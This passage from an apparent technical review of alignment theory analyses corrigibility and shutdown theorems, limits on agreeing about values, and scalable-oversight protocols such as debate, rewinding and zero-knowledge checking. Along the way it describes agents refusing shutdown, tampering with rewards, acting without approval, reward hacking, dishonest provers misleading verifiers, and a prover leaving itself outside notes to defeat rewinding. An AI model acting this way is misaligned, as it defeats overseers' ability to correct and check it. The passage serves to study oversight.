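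The theorem assumes that the agent receives no reward after shutdown and that it can tamper with its rewards, replacing them all with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one. It also assumes that some states people regard as catastrophic give positive rewards. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects any positive reward from continuing will refuse to shut down. If genuine rewards are at most 10 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent can earn a discounted total of at most 100 without tampering, but 210 by tampering to get 21 per step. The agent will also pass through a catastrophic state if doing so leads to a large enough reward.

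Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across environments like these. His solution gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. He calls the order lexicographic, which normally means that no gain in a lower score can make up for any loss in a higher one. But he multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so the agent still maximises a single number. The calculation in his proof implies that this agent would also tamper with its rewards if it could do so on the terms the theorem assumes. His solution works in a setting without that option, and it rewards waiting directly. Maximising a single number therefore isn't enough to create the obstacle, which comes from the theorem's assumptions about shutdown, tampering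 and catastrophes.

For a single decision, the weights ensure, as Nayebi intended, that an agent always scores higher by waiting for approval than by acting without it. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that waits gets 7 points for waiting and loses at most 8 on everything else, so its total is at least −1. An agent that acts without approval loses 7 points and gains at most 5 elsewhere, so its total is at most −2.

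Over many decisions, a patient agent can gain from acting without approval. One unapproved action lowers its score by 14 points, the difference between +7 and −7. If the action has no side effects that the other scores detect, and raises the task score from −1 to 1 in every later round, an agent that barely discounts the future comes out ahead after eight rounds. This trade is the danger that Thornley's Third Theorem describes. A truly strict priority, like the one Benavoli and colleagues propose, would rule it out.

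Nayebi extends his guarantee to many rounds, but the proof requires a very impatient agent, one with a small discount factor γ. Each safety margin, the least the agent loses in one round by breaking a rule, must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total the weights allow in a round. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 1 and B is 20, so γ must be below 1/41. Nayebi writes that suitable weights exist for γ up to about 1/3 in the best case, but he treats each weight as if it could be raised without raising the others. For every margin to be at least 1, the first weight must exceed 2 and the next three must each exceed 1, so B is more than 5 and γ must be below 1/11. For more patient agents, he suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range. Clipping them all to one range also limits the margins, so it can't help once γ reaches ½.

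An agent also has to learn the scores. Nayebi shows that in a single round the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. With the weights above and errors of 0.01 in each, that chance is at most about 12%. This result assumes that the learned total is accurate for every possible history, including those with methods of manipulation that nobody thought of in training. Nayebi's agent dislikes acting without approval, so Thornley's assumption 3 does not hold for it, but Thornley's doubt about whether such a dislike will generalise also applies.

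Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. If an overseer approves every request without checking it, a perfectly corrigible agent will carry out any harmful task it is given. Nayebi's guarantee that the agent benefits people therefore also assumes that the overseer shuts it down whenever letting it continue looks worse than stopping it.

### Checking an agent after an attack

An attacker might overwrite the agent's five scores, so Nayebi also asks whether an inspector could check a modified agent. He proves, by the usual reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent has any chance of violating corrigibility. He extends the result to agents that can consult the records of an oversight protocol such as debate. An inspector could still compare a particular agent's code with a trusted copy.

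Nayebi then considers the case where the inspector looks at only a fixed number of steps, at most polynomial in the size of the agent and environment. He calls an agent safe if its chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. He claims that a randomised algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, and that the check can protect private data and has a zero-knowledge proof.

The proof doesn't establish this. The inspector runs the agent many times in simulation, adds random noise to protect privacy, and approves the agent if the estimated violation rate is below 25%, so an agent that breaks the rules in 10% of runs would usually pass.

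A better proof is unlikely to establish the exact claim. An environment could toss a coin to set each variable of a logical formula, and the agent could misbehave exactly when the formula comes out true. Its chance of misbehaving is then zero if and only if no setting of the variables makes the formula true. An algorithm that decided this in randomised polynomial time would solve every problem in NP just as fast, which most theorists think impossible. The inspector can still catch agents that misbehave often, and more runs would catch rarer failures, but a check that covers 1,000 steps can't detect misbehaviour that starts at step 1,001.

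### What a broader theorem would have to show

Thornley's three theorems and Nayebi's result about single rewards are impossibility results only for agents whose preferences or rewards meet the stated conditions. The designs above either fall outside those conditions or accept what the theorems predict. Nayebi's undecidability theorem is unconditional, but it concerns an inspector who must judge every agent, so it doesn't rule out building a corrigible one.

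A theorem that ruled out corrigibility in general would have to derive the conditions from usefulness itself. It would need to show that any agent able to do certain tasks to a certain standard will sometimes resist or seek shutdown, whatever preferences it has, if any. Thornley argues informally that useful agents are discriminating and patient, but he doesn't prove that they must have complete preferences. The theorem would also need to exclude systems like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which Thornley counts as easy to shut down because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and can't prevent it.

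The hardest part would be defining usefulness. If the definition includes what an agent gains by delaying its own shutdown, an agent that accepts shutdown will score lower almost by definition, and the theorem would be true but uninteresting. If it compares agents only over runs of the same length, Cullen and colleagues' grid-world agents score close to the maximum without favouring longer runs. An interesting theorem would require finding work that people want done, that doesn't itself depend on avoiding shutdown, and that only an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed could do well.

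## Lower bounds on reaching agreement about values

Nayebi gave his corrigible agent only five scores partly because of another of his theorems, about how much communication it takes to agree on many objectives. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) presents this theorem as a limit on alignment itself, not just on particular methods. The theorem allows the participants unlimited computing power and any way of exchanging messages. Nayebi concludes that giving an AI system all human values is intractable.

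### Agreement within a tolerance

The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of the D possible states of the world. For a chatbot, a state might be one whole conversation, including everything the chatbot did during it. Each agent starts with a prior, which is its own beliefs about how likely each state is, and private information that rules out some states.

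The agents then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, expected scores of 0.70 and 0.71 count as agreement, and two agents' expected scores for an objective can differ by more than 0.01 as long as this happens less than 5% of the time.

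Nayebi's model extends a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability. In 2005 Aaronson worked out how many messages such people need to reach approximate agreement. Nayebi added multiple objectives and let the priors differ. All his agents would give a known state the same scores, so they disagree only about which state they are in. The model can therefore represent a dispute about values only as uncertainty about a fact, such as what people would approve of.

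### Why every objective costs bits

The most general bound is that, for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs at least a fixed multiple of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. A case with two agents and one objective shows where the log(1/ε) comes from. Alice and Bob each privately know a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the two. Before they talk, if Alice has 0.9, she expects a score of 0.7, because Bob's number is 0.5 on average. If Bob has 0.1, he expects 0.3.

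Suppose Alice and Bob's estimates must always end up within 0.01 of each other. By the end of a conversation, what each has said narrows their number to some range. As the two numbers vary within these ranges, the gap between the estimates varies by half the sum of the ranges' widths. It must stay between −0.01 and 0.01, so the widths can add up to at most 0.04. One conversation can therefore cover at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of all possible pairs of numbers, so Alice and Bob need at least 2,500 different conversations. Eleven bits allow only 2,048, so they need 12. Twelve are enough, because each can send the first six binary digits of their number.

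With 1,000 objectives, each with its own pair of private numbers, the same reasoning shows that a protocol needs 2,500 to the power of 1,000 possible conversations, and therefore at least 11,288 bits. Handling the objectives one at a time takes 12,000 bits, so a better protocol could save at most about 6%. More computing power doesn't help, because the bound depends only on the number of possible conversations. Nayebi's hard case is similar, with private information and a uniform prior that everyone shares.

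### Twenty agents and a coordinator

The argument for extending the bound from two agents to N is weaker. An earlier version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents, which assumes that no message can serve two pairs. But suppose 20 agents each hold a private number between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of all 20. Nineteen of them send the first eight binary digits of their number to the twentieth, who sends each of them an eight-bit approximation of the average. Everyone then knows that the average lies in the same interval, which is less than 0.01 wide, so their estimates agree.

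With 20 agents, the coordinator's method takes 304 bits, whereas a separate 12-bit exchange for each of the 190 pairs would take 2,280. With 40 agents, the totals are 624 and 9,360 bits. Some other objective might need a number of bits proportional to N², where N is the number of agents, but adding up the bits for each pair doesn't prove that such an objective exists.

Nayebi considers the number of objectives the more basic limit in practice. People care much more about whether AI systems agree with them than about whether the systems agree with one another.

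### When the number of states matters

The general bound doesn't include D, but Nayebi derives one that does for protocols in which each bit of a message shifts the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor, and in which the agents first arrive at a common prior. These protocols need at least a fixed multiple of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν is a lower limit on the prior distance, the total amount by which two agents' probabilities differ. If one agent gives rain a probability of 50% and another gives it 60%, they differ by 0.1 on rain and 0.1 on no rain, so their prior distance is 0.2.

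Nayebi also describes a protocol that always reaches agreement, using at most a fixed multiple of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. Each message can be as simple as "high", "medium" or "low". The table shows the values of the three formulas for ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.1, without the fixed multiples.

| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | States (D) | General lower bound, bits | Lower bound for limited shifts, bits | Upper bound, messages |
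|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 27,000 | 8 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 270,000 | 8 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 170,000 | 2.7 million | 8 × 10^20 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 1,700 | 25 million | 8 × 10^13 |

Nayebi says that the upper bound matches the lower bound for limited shifts except for an added polynomial term. In the first row, that term is about three billion times the lower bound, so the true requirement could lie almost anywhere between the two bounds.

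The factor D in the lower bound comes from an extreme disagreement. In the hard case, one agent thinks each state on a list is more likely than the one before by a fixed factor, and the other thinks it is less likely by the same factor. With 1,000 states and ν = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so one agent thinks the last state is about 10^43 times as likely as the first, and the other thinks the reverse. If each bit can change each agent's odds by a factor of at most 3, they need at least 91 bits to close the gap. With a million states, they need about 91,000.

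The calculation depends only on the odds between the two ends of the list. If the agents' odds for any two states differed by a factor of at most a million, the same argument would give a lower bound of only seven bits, however long the list. So the bound grows with the number of states only if people's disagreements also become more extreme.

### Agents that can only sample

Nayebi next considers agents with limited computing power, which can learn about priors and objectives only by sampling states and looking up their scores. His protocol may take time exponential in D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, he calculates about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps if their exchange must also resemble one between ideal reasoners. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. An older version of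 the calculation, with different constants, gave 10 to the power of 26 billion.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for protocols of this kind. If two priors differ only about one very rare state, with probability ν, the agents need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference. If ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, a world with only 100 states can require about 3 × 10^43 samples. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in any large state space.

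That conclusion is too broad. The bound depends on what the agent can access, because an agent that can read how an objective works may find the rare state without sampling, just as a white-box reader may find a hidden trigger. The example also hardly affects agreement as Nayebi defines it. Two agents with the same information whose beliefs differ by less than 10^−43 expect almost exactly the same score, so they already agree. The rare state matters if the tolerance is extraordinarily small or the objective is specifically about rare disasters. Nayebi notes that the framework can represent rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

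### How many separate values people have

The 12,000 bits that settle Alice and Bob's 1,000 objectives are 1,500 bytes, less than a page of text. When the number of bits is proportional to M, the number of objectives, it becomes prohibitive only if M is enormous, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 2 × 10^90 states, and no brain could store a separate value for each. People's values across all those situations must therefore follow from something much shorter, which they could in principle communicate instead.

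Reaching agreement about values might be very hard, because people can't write down everything that shapes their judgments. Human time is also scarcer than bandwidth. Someone who rated a million objectives, one every ten seconds, would need about 347 eight-hour days.

The bits required for each objective add up only if the objectives are also independent. Suppose 1,000 objectives are all known weighted averages of the same ten. If Alice and Bob agree on those ten to within 0.01, they agree on all 1,000 to within 0.01, so they need 120 bits instead of 12,000.

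Structure can also help when there are many states. Nayebi accepts that agreement is tractable in large state spaces when agents can describe their updated beliefs compactly or sample from them efficiently. If an agent's beliefs about the 300 facts are independent of one another, 300 probabilities describe its beliefs about all 2 × 10^90 states. About 18,400 samples are then enough to estimate any expected score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states there are. Real facts are rarely independent, though, and an unusual combination of them may be what makes a situation dangerous.

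### Whether pretraining pays for the bits

A common objection is that language models learn a great deal about human values during pretraining, when they are first trained on huge amounts of text. Human values could be large and complicated and still be almost entirely deducible from that text. People would then only need to supply a pointer to the part of the model's knowledge that it should act on. For instance, choosing among a trillion candidate descriptions of human values takes only 40 bits.

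Nayebi replies that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of hypotheses, and that somebody has to resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining to construct it. The lower bound therefore applies at whatever stage the bits are supplied. His critics accept this but answer that some bits are much easier to supply than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens contains roughly 10^15 bits, more than the network can store.

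Nayebi is right about the total, but the critics have the stronger practical argument. If the text already contains the information that people would otherwise have to send, the model doesn't start from the hard case, where each side knows things the other has no way to learn. It is still uncertain whether the text contains enough about what people value and whether a short pointer would pick out the right description, and counting bits can't settle either question.

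In his 2025 slides, Nayebi also uses the bounds against two proposals. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The other is connecting brains to computers. The theorem is weak evidence against the second, because it sets a minimum number of bits to exchange but doesn't limit how fast they travel. At 12 bits each, a billion objectives would take 12 seconds over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. A brain interface would fail for this reason only if the number of independent objectives were astronomically large, though it might well fail for other reasons.

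### Asking for less agreement

Nayebi draws practical advice from the bounds, and most of it doesn't depend on the disputed factors. He recommends agreeing on a small set of values for each setting, or on a small set that nearly everyone can accept, such as keeping AI systems under human control. For example, a coding assistant needs to write working, well-documented programs, and its users don't have to settle other ethical questions first. Developers can also rank objectives, delegate some decisions, or leave some questions until they come up.

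To deal with large state spaces, he suggests testing the most safety-critical situations intensively instead of covering every state evenly. According to the slides, developers could also pass a model's outputs through a classifier that people can steer, or put an agent through long interactions in extreme settings. This is sensible, but developers then have to know which situations are critical, and a danger nobody listed gets no extra tests.

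Agreeing on what to do is often easier than agreeing on scores. Suppose Alice expects surgery to score 0.6, Bob expects it to score 0.9, and both expect no treatment to score 0.2. Their scores for surgery differ by far more than a tolerance of 0.01, but both would choose surgery. Nayebi's framework can represent agreement on what to do by using objectives that record only which action is best.

An AI system that stops when a person tells it to doesn't need to share that person's estimate of anything. Agreement also wouldn't be enough for alignment, since agents can agree and all be wrong, and the model covers only honest messages. Nayebi argues that errors and deception would only make agreement harder to reach, but developers who accept a less demanding goal may avoid much of the difficulty.

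The growth in proportion to M is an unconditional impossibility because no protocol can do better for suitable independent objectives. The bound that grows with D is class-relative, since it covers only protocols with limited shifts that first reach a common prior. The claim that aligning AI with all human values is intractable depends on the further premise that those values amount to an enormous number of independent objectives on which people and AI systems must agree. Nayebi's theorems don't establish that premise, and the limits of human memory count against it.

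## Oversight when human judgment is the oracle

People and AI systems don't need to agree on values in advance if someone can judge each piece of work as it comes. But a long task can involve thousands of judgments, more than anyone has time to make. Researchers on scalable oversight therefore look for protocols in which AI systems do most of the work and a person, whom they usually treat as an oracle, answers only a few well-chosen questions.

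An oracle result means something different when the oracle is human judgment. Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracles are imaginary, since no real computer can consult a list of planted strings, so their theorem limits only proofs about P and NP. The person who judges an AI system's work is real, and the protocol learns about their judgment only by asking. A theorem that no protocol works with a certain oracle therefore limits the protocols themselves, because it means that none can be guaranteed to work with every judge.

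### Questions that a person cannot answer

The proof that IP equals PSPACE lets a verifier check a single prover, but the verifier must finish by evaluating a polynomial at points such as 5 and 7. Suppose the claim involves a lawyer who accepts contract clause 0 and rejects clause 1. With 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the linear polynomial that matches these verdicts is 1 − t, and its value at 5 is −4. The verifier needs that value but can't ask the lawyer for a verdict on clause 5, because there is no such clause. If the verdicts cover every possible clause of 1,000 bits, the value at a typical point depends on all 2 to the power of 1,000 of them. Aaronson and Wigderson could assume an algebraic oracle that supplies such values, but a person can't supply them.

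A debate relies only on questions that a person can answer. Suppose an AI system claims that every one of a contract's 300 clauses has an explanation that would satisfy a lawyer. A critic picks a clause, the system explains it, and the lawyer reads both and answers one question about a real clause: whether the explanation is satisfactory. If both sides play perfectly, the system wins when its claim is true, because it can explain any clause the critic picks, and the critic wins when the claim is false, by picking a clause that has no satisfactory explanation.

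This is a short version of the two-player formula game, with the lawyer's verdict as part of the formula. Longer claims need more turns. The game is PSPACE-complete, and it works the same way when the formula includes calls to an oracle. Two perfect debaters can therefore convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, whatever the oracle.

A table of random bits shows what the second debater adds. It has 2^m rows and m columns, and everyone can look up entries one at a time. Suppose someone claims that no row is all zeros. In a debate, the opponent names a row, the defender points to a 1 in it, and the judge looks up only that entry. But if the table is large, a verifier with a single prover would probably miss a change of one row to zeros, even though that change would make the claim false. Chang and colleagues used essentially this table to show that for almost every oracle,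 some claims in coNP have no interactive proof with a single prover.

Similar differences appear for larger classes of problems:

| Problems the verifier can check | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers needed with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate with each other | Two competing debaters who can question fresh copies of each other |
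| RE, which includes the halting problem | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

A certificate for a NEXP problem can be exponentially long, such as a timetable for so many exams that only a program could list them all. Without an oracle, the verifier can question two provers separately and compare their answers. The proof that this works also relies on finite fields, and Chang and colleagues found that the result too fails for almost every oracle.

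The debate version, called cross-examination, lets one debater question fresh copies of its opponent, none of which has access to the questions put to the others. A debater defending an exam timetable loses if one copy puts chemistry on Monday morning, another puts physics at the same time, and some student takes both. The copies can reliably avoid such clashes only by answering from a single timetable fixed beforehand.

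No real computer could store the unlimited table in the last row, so that result is mainly a curiosity. The debates also assume two opponents who both play to win and play perfectly, whereas the protocols without an oracle work even if every prover lies.

### A heuristic and its limits

*How to Avoid Debate* quotes a rule from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. A result relativizes if its protocol still works when everyone can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

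The rule is only a heuristic. The team didn't define exactly which results it counts as non-relativizing, and someone may find a useful protocol that breaks the rule. That would be good news, since non-relativizing methods are often more powerful. The rule also applies only where something like human judgment decides the answer, so it doesn't cover verifiers that check formal proofs. Nor does it cover the "self-proving" models that *How to Avoid Debate* mentions, which learn to prove their answers correct for problems that already have interactive proofs.

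Satisfying the rule doesn't make a protocol safe either. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition, but AI systems may also have intuitions they can't explain. Adding a second oracle to represent those intuitions leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments. The usual definition also assumes that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people's answers vary.

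The rule would matter less if someone had a readable model of human judgment. Suppose developers train a neural network to predict the lawyer's verdicts. The network is an ordinary computation, so a prover and verifier can turn it into polynomials and use the methods behind IP = PSPACE, with no second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* describes one of its protocols as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

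Such a proof would be about the network, however, not the lawyer. If the network agrees with her on 99% of clauses, it will misjudge about three in a contract of 300. Random tests can estimate how often the two disagree on ordinary clauses, but an AI system that drafts the contract might choose wording on which they differ. A readable model would therefore replace a proven limit on protocols with the unsolved problem of predicting her judgment. That could still be worthwhile for tasks where a few wrong verdicts do little harm.

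Cryptographers design hash functions to suit the proof systems they have, and Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, found strong evidence that such tailoring is unavoidable. Nobody can redesign a lawyer's judgment in this way, but if her verdicts on all 300 clauses followed from ten principles, a verifier could ask her about those principles and work out her verdicts.

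### What a single prover cannot do

Even when a verifier can check a claim, she may need to ask many questions. She can check a contract of 300 clauses by asking the lawyer about every clause, but she would like a single AI system to convince her with far fewer questions to the lawyer. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that no protocol can guarantee this in general. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed.

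Suppose the lawyer would accept every clause of the contract but one, and a dishonest prover claims that she would accept that one too. The prover runs the honest prover's program and changes a single verdict, so it sends the same messages an honest prover would send about a good contract. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause. If the verifier must accept good contracts at least two-thirds of the time and bad ones at most one-third of the time, it needs at least a one-in-three chance of asking about the bad clause, wherever that clause is. This means asking the lawyer about at least 100 clauses on average. To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the verifier must ask about at least 294 on average.

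More rounds of conversation don't help, because the dishonest prover can imitate the honest one throughout. Assuming that provers have limited computing power doesn't help either, because the dishonest prover needs only slightly more computation than an honest one.

Barbara and colleagues showed that the limit holds on average over random oracles, not just in rare cases, using a computation whose result depends on every answer. If a computation makes t queries to the oracle, the number of queries the verifier makes must grow in proportion to t. For claims that rest on a certificate, they also proved that the prover's messages must grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier may make many more than t queries.

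The paper contrasts its theorem with the relativization barrier, which supplies some of its techniques, because the theorem holds "regardless of any underlying techniques" used to build a protocol. This impossibility is access-relative, since it applies to every single-prover protocol that can learn the oracle's answers only by querying it. It doesn't show that every task is this hard to check, because real judgments often follow patterns and many tasks don't depend on every answer.

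Debate avoids the limit because an honest opponent can point to the bad clause, so the lawyer only has to read that clause. But the lawyer then relies on the opponent to find the clause and to want to expose it. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. Two copies of the same model might share a blind spot, or might both gain from getting the contract approved. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

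### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* avoids the limit by restricting the computation instead. It calls a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose an AI system has to say whether most of 10,000 product reviews are favourable, and 6,000 are. To claim otherwise, it must misreport at least 1,000 reviews, or 10%. If a verifier picks 44 of its answers at random and has a person check them, the chance of finding no false ones is less than 1%.

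Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier has to know that each follow-up question was the right one given answers she may not have checked. A dishonest prover could exploit this by choosing among many slightly different versions of the earlier answers. The protocol therefore makes the prover first send a checksum (a short summary that depends on the whole list) for each level of answers, then prove that everything it says later fits those checksums. The number of questions the person must answer grows with the number of levels, though a version that relies on cryptography avoids this growth.

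*How to Avoid Debate* defends robustness as a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right is of little use. It suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority view.

That works for the reviews, but not for the paper's opening example, in which every passage of a long legal contract must be correct. If three lawyers judge each of 300 clauses, changing two of their 900 verdicts can hide a bad clause. With more lawyers per clause, the fraction of verdicts that someone must change falls towards 1 in 600, so adding lawyers makes the task slightly less robust. It would help to ask whether a random half of the contract contains a bad clause, because one bad clause would affect about half of the answers, but each answer would require reading 150 clauses. When one hidden flaw can spoil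 a task, an honest opponent is much more useful than spot checks.

The second way around the earlier impossibility proof in *How to Avoid Debate* is to assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier can then query it at points such as 5 and 7, and one query is enough. The proof doesn't apply here because it needs two oracles that differ in very few answers, and two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere. The paper suggests using this protocol for databases, since any database can be extended to such a polynomial by a standard method. The protocol is less useful for human judgment, because computing the extension at a typical point requires every judgment in advance.

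All these protocols treat the person's answers as correct by definition, although people may be wrong about some questions without knowing which. One proposal for debate lets the opponent overrule the person on a small fraction of questions, so the defender wins only with an argument that survives those changes. A list of the overruled questions could be too long to write down, so a frozen copy of the opponent would decide whether to overrule each answer. The judge could test this copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too often.

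It is hard to decide which set of questions the small fraction should be measured over. People may be right about 99% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer towards the other 1%. Developers can see which questions their debaters raise, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly. The frozen copy would also need to have worked out its objections in advance, which may be very hard.

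### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues use the fact that an AI system, unlike a human witness, can be reset. Whoever runs the system can save a snapshot, ask a question, restore the snapshot and ask something else. The restored system doesn't remember the first question, so its second answer can't depend on that question.

In their protocol, the prover works out a long record of the oracle's answers but doesn't send it. The verifier rewinds the prover to the moment it fixed the record and asks for one entry, then repeats this for each entry she needs. Cryptographers normally use a hash function to make a prover commit to such a record, but rewinding makes the hash function unnecessary. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage now that AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which were still under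 review when they wrote. If correct, those results also lead to a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem that much of today's cryptography relies on.

They tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses. At the largest size, the verifier used about 80 guesses and took an eighth of the time that computing the vote directly would take. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

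The test shows that the protocol runs, but not yet that it is needed. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the vote was robust. They point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses herself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or uses them to choose later questions.

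Checking takes less work with rewinding, but the limit on a single prover remains. The protocol still requires a robust computation, because a prover that always pretends one bad clause is acceptable will give consistent answers after every restart. The verifier would still have to ask the lawyer about at least 100 of the 300 clauses. Guan and colleagues also show that rewinding one prover is about as powerful as questioning several provers who can't communicate, and Chang and colleagues had already found that, for almost every oracle, such provers can't prove everything in NEXP. Cross-examination succeeds because it combines fresh copies with competition.

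The guarantee also fails if the prover can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI system that can write to an outside file or send messages to another system could leave itself a record of earlier questions.

### Checking a claim without learning the secret

Sometimes a verifier would accept slow checking if it protected private data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses medical records to assess whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is right but shouldn't see the records, and checking the conclusion takes a doctor's judgment. In another example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The paper shows that no protocol can prove results while keeping the data private for every computation that consults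 an oracle, even if the verifier may take much longer than the computation itself.

The proof uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and a zero means the molecule passes. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the secret is which row. Each row has a 1 in 2^m chance of being all zeros, so a table has one such row on average. The chance that a table has none is (7/8)^8, or about 34%, when m = 3, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as m grows. Even when a large table has such a row, nobody can realistically find it by searching.

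Suppose a protocol keeps the secret and the real table has no all-zero row. A dishonest prover picks a row at random, say row 12, and runs the honest prover's program with 12 as the secret. When the program looks up an entry in row 12, the dishonest prover returns zero. It answers all other queries from the real table. The claim is false, so the verifier should reject it.

Now imagine a second table that is the same except that row 12 really is all zeros. An honest prover with that table would send the same messages, but now the claim is true and the verifier should accept it. Her queries also get the same answers in both cases unless she looks at row 12, so she must usually look at row 12 to reach the right verdict in each case. But then an honest prover gives away the secret, because the verifier can see which of the rows she looked at is all zeros.

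The proof shows that, for large m, the chances of wrongly rejecting a true claim, wrongly accepting a false one and revealing the secret must add up to more than 0.36. If each kind of wrong verdict has a 1% chance, the protocol reveals the secret more than a third of the time. The result therefore rules out zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true, as well as any weaker protocol that leaks some information but reliably keeps the verifier from recovering the whole secret.

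Adding an opponent doesn't help, although it did help with the number of questions. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the defender knows it, the opponent and the judge can pool what they learn and act as a single verifier, so the same proof applies. Robustness doesn't solve the problem either, because a single spot check on a molecule reveals its whole structure to whoever requests the test.

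The theorem shows only that some computations can't stay private. In the table, the entries are independent, and the verifier must name a row to ask about it. But real tests on similar molecules give related results, and a doctor's question about one blood value reveals far less than a full medical record. A protocol designed for one such task could still protect the data.

### Signed answers

The proof depends on the verifier having to confirm an answer by asking the oracle herself. Chiesa and colleagues remove that need by having the oracle sign each answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer introduced signed random oracles in 2010, and the new paper extends the idea to private checking with any oracle.

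In the simplest protocol, the prover would send every question, answer and signature. The verifier could check them without asking the oracle, but she would also see the secret. The prover instead keeps this record private and proves that it has one with valid signatures that leads to the claimed result. Standard zero-knowledge methods apply because checking the record is an ordinary computation that doesn't consult the oracle. A prover could support a false claim only by forging a signature.

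This also solves the earlier problem of checking quickly, without an honest opponent or a robust computation. It assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. It also assumes a trustworthy signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the key safe. The secret stays hidden from the verifier but not from the signer (the doctor or laboratory), who sees every question.

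But signatures don't reduce the amount of human judgment needed. The lawyer would have to read and sign a verdict on all 300 clauses, whereas in a debate the AI systems predict her verdicts and she reads only one clause. Signing works better when the answers come from a laboratory or a database, or when many verifiers need to check work based on the same answers. Developers could instead run a model of the lawyer on trusted hardware that signs its outputs, but the signatures wouldn't show that the lawyer would have given the same answers.

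## Obfuscated arguments and the cost of judging a debate

A lawyer can settle a debate about a contract by reading a single clause, but only if the honest debater knows which clause is bad. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often give an argument with an error that is very hard to locate, even when both sides know it is there. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

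### An error that neither side can find

Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent, Bob, runs a fast test which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the numbers up to the 617-digit number's square root into ten ranges, each about equally likely to contain the smaller prime, and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but if factoring is hard, neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob has to pick one to challenge, and Alice then splits that range into ten. After six rounds, he has a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the false subclaim every time.

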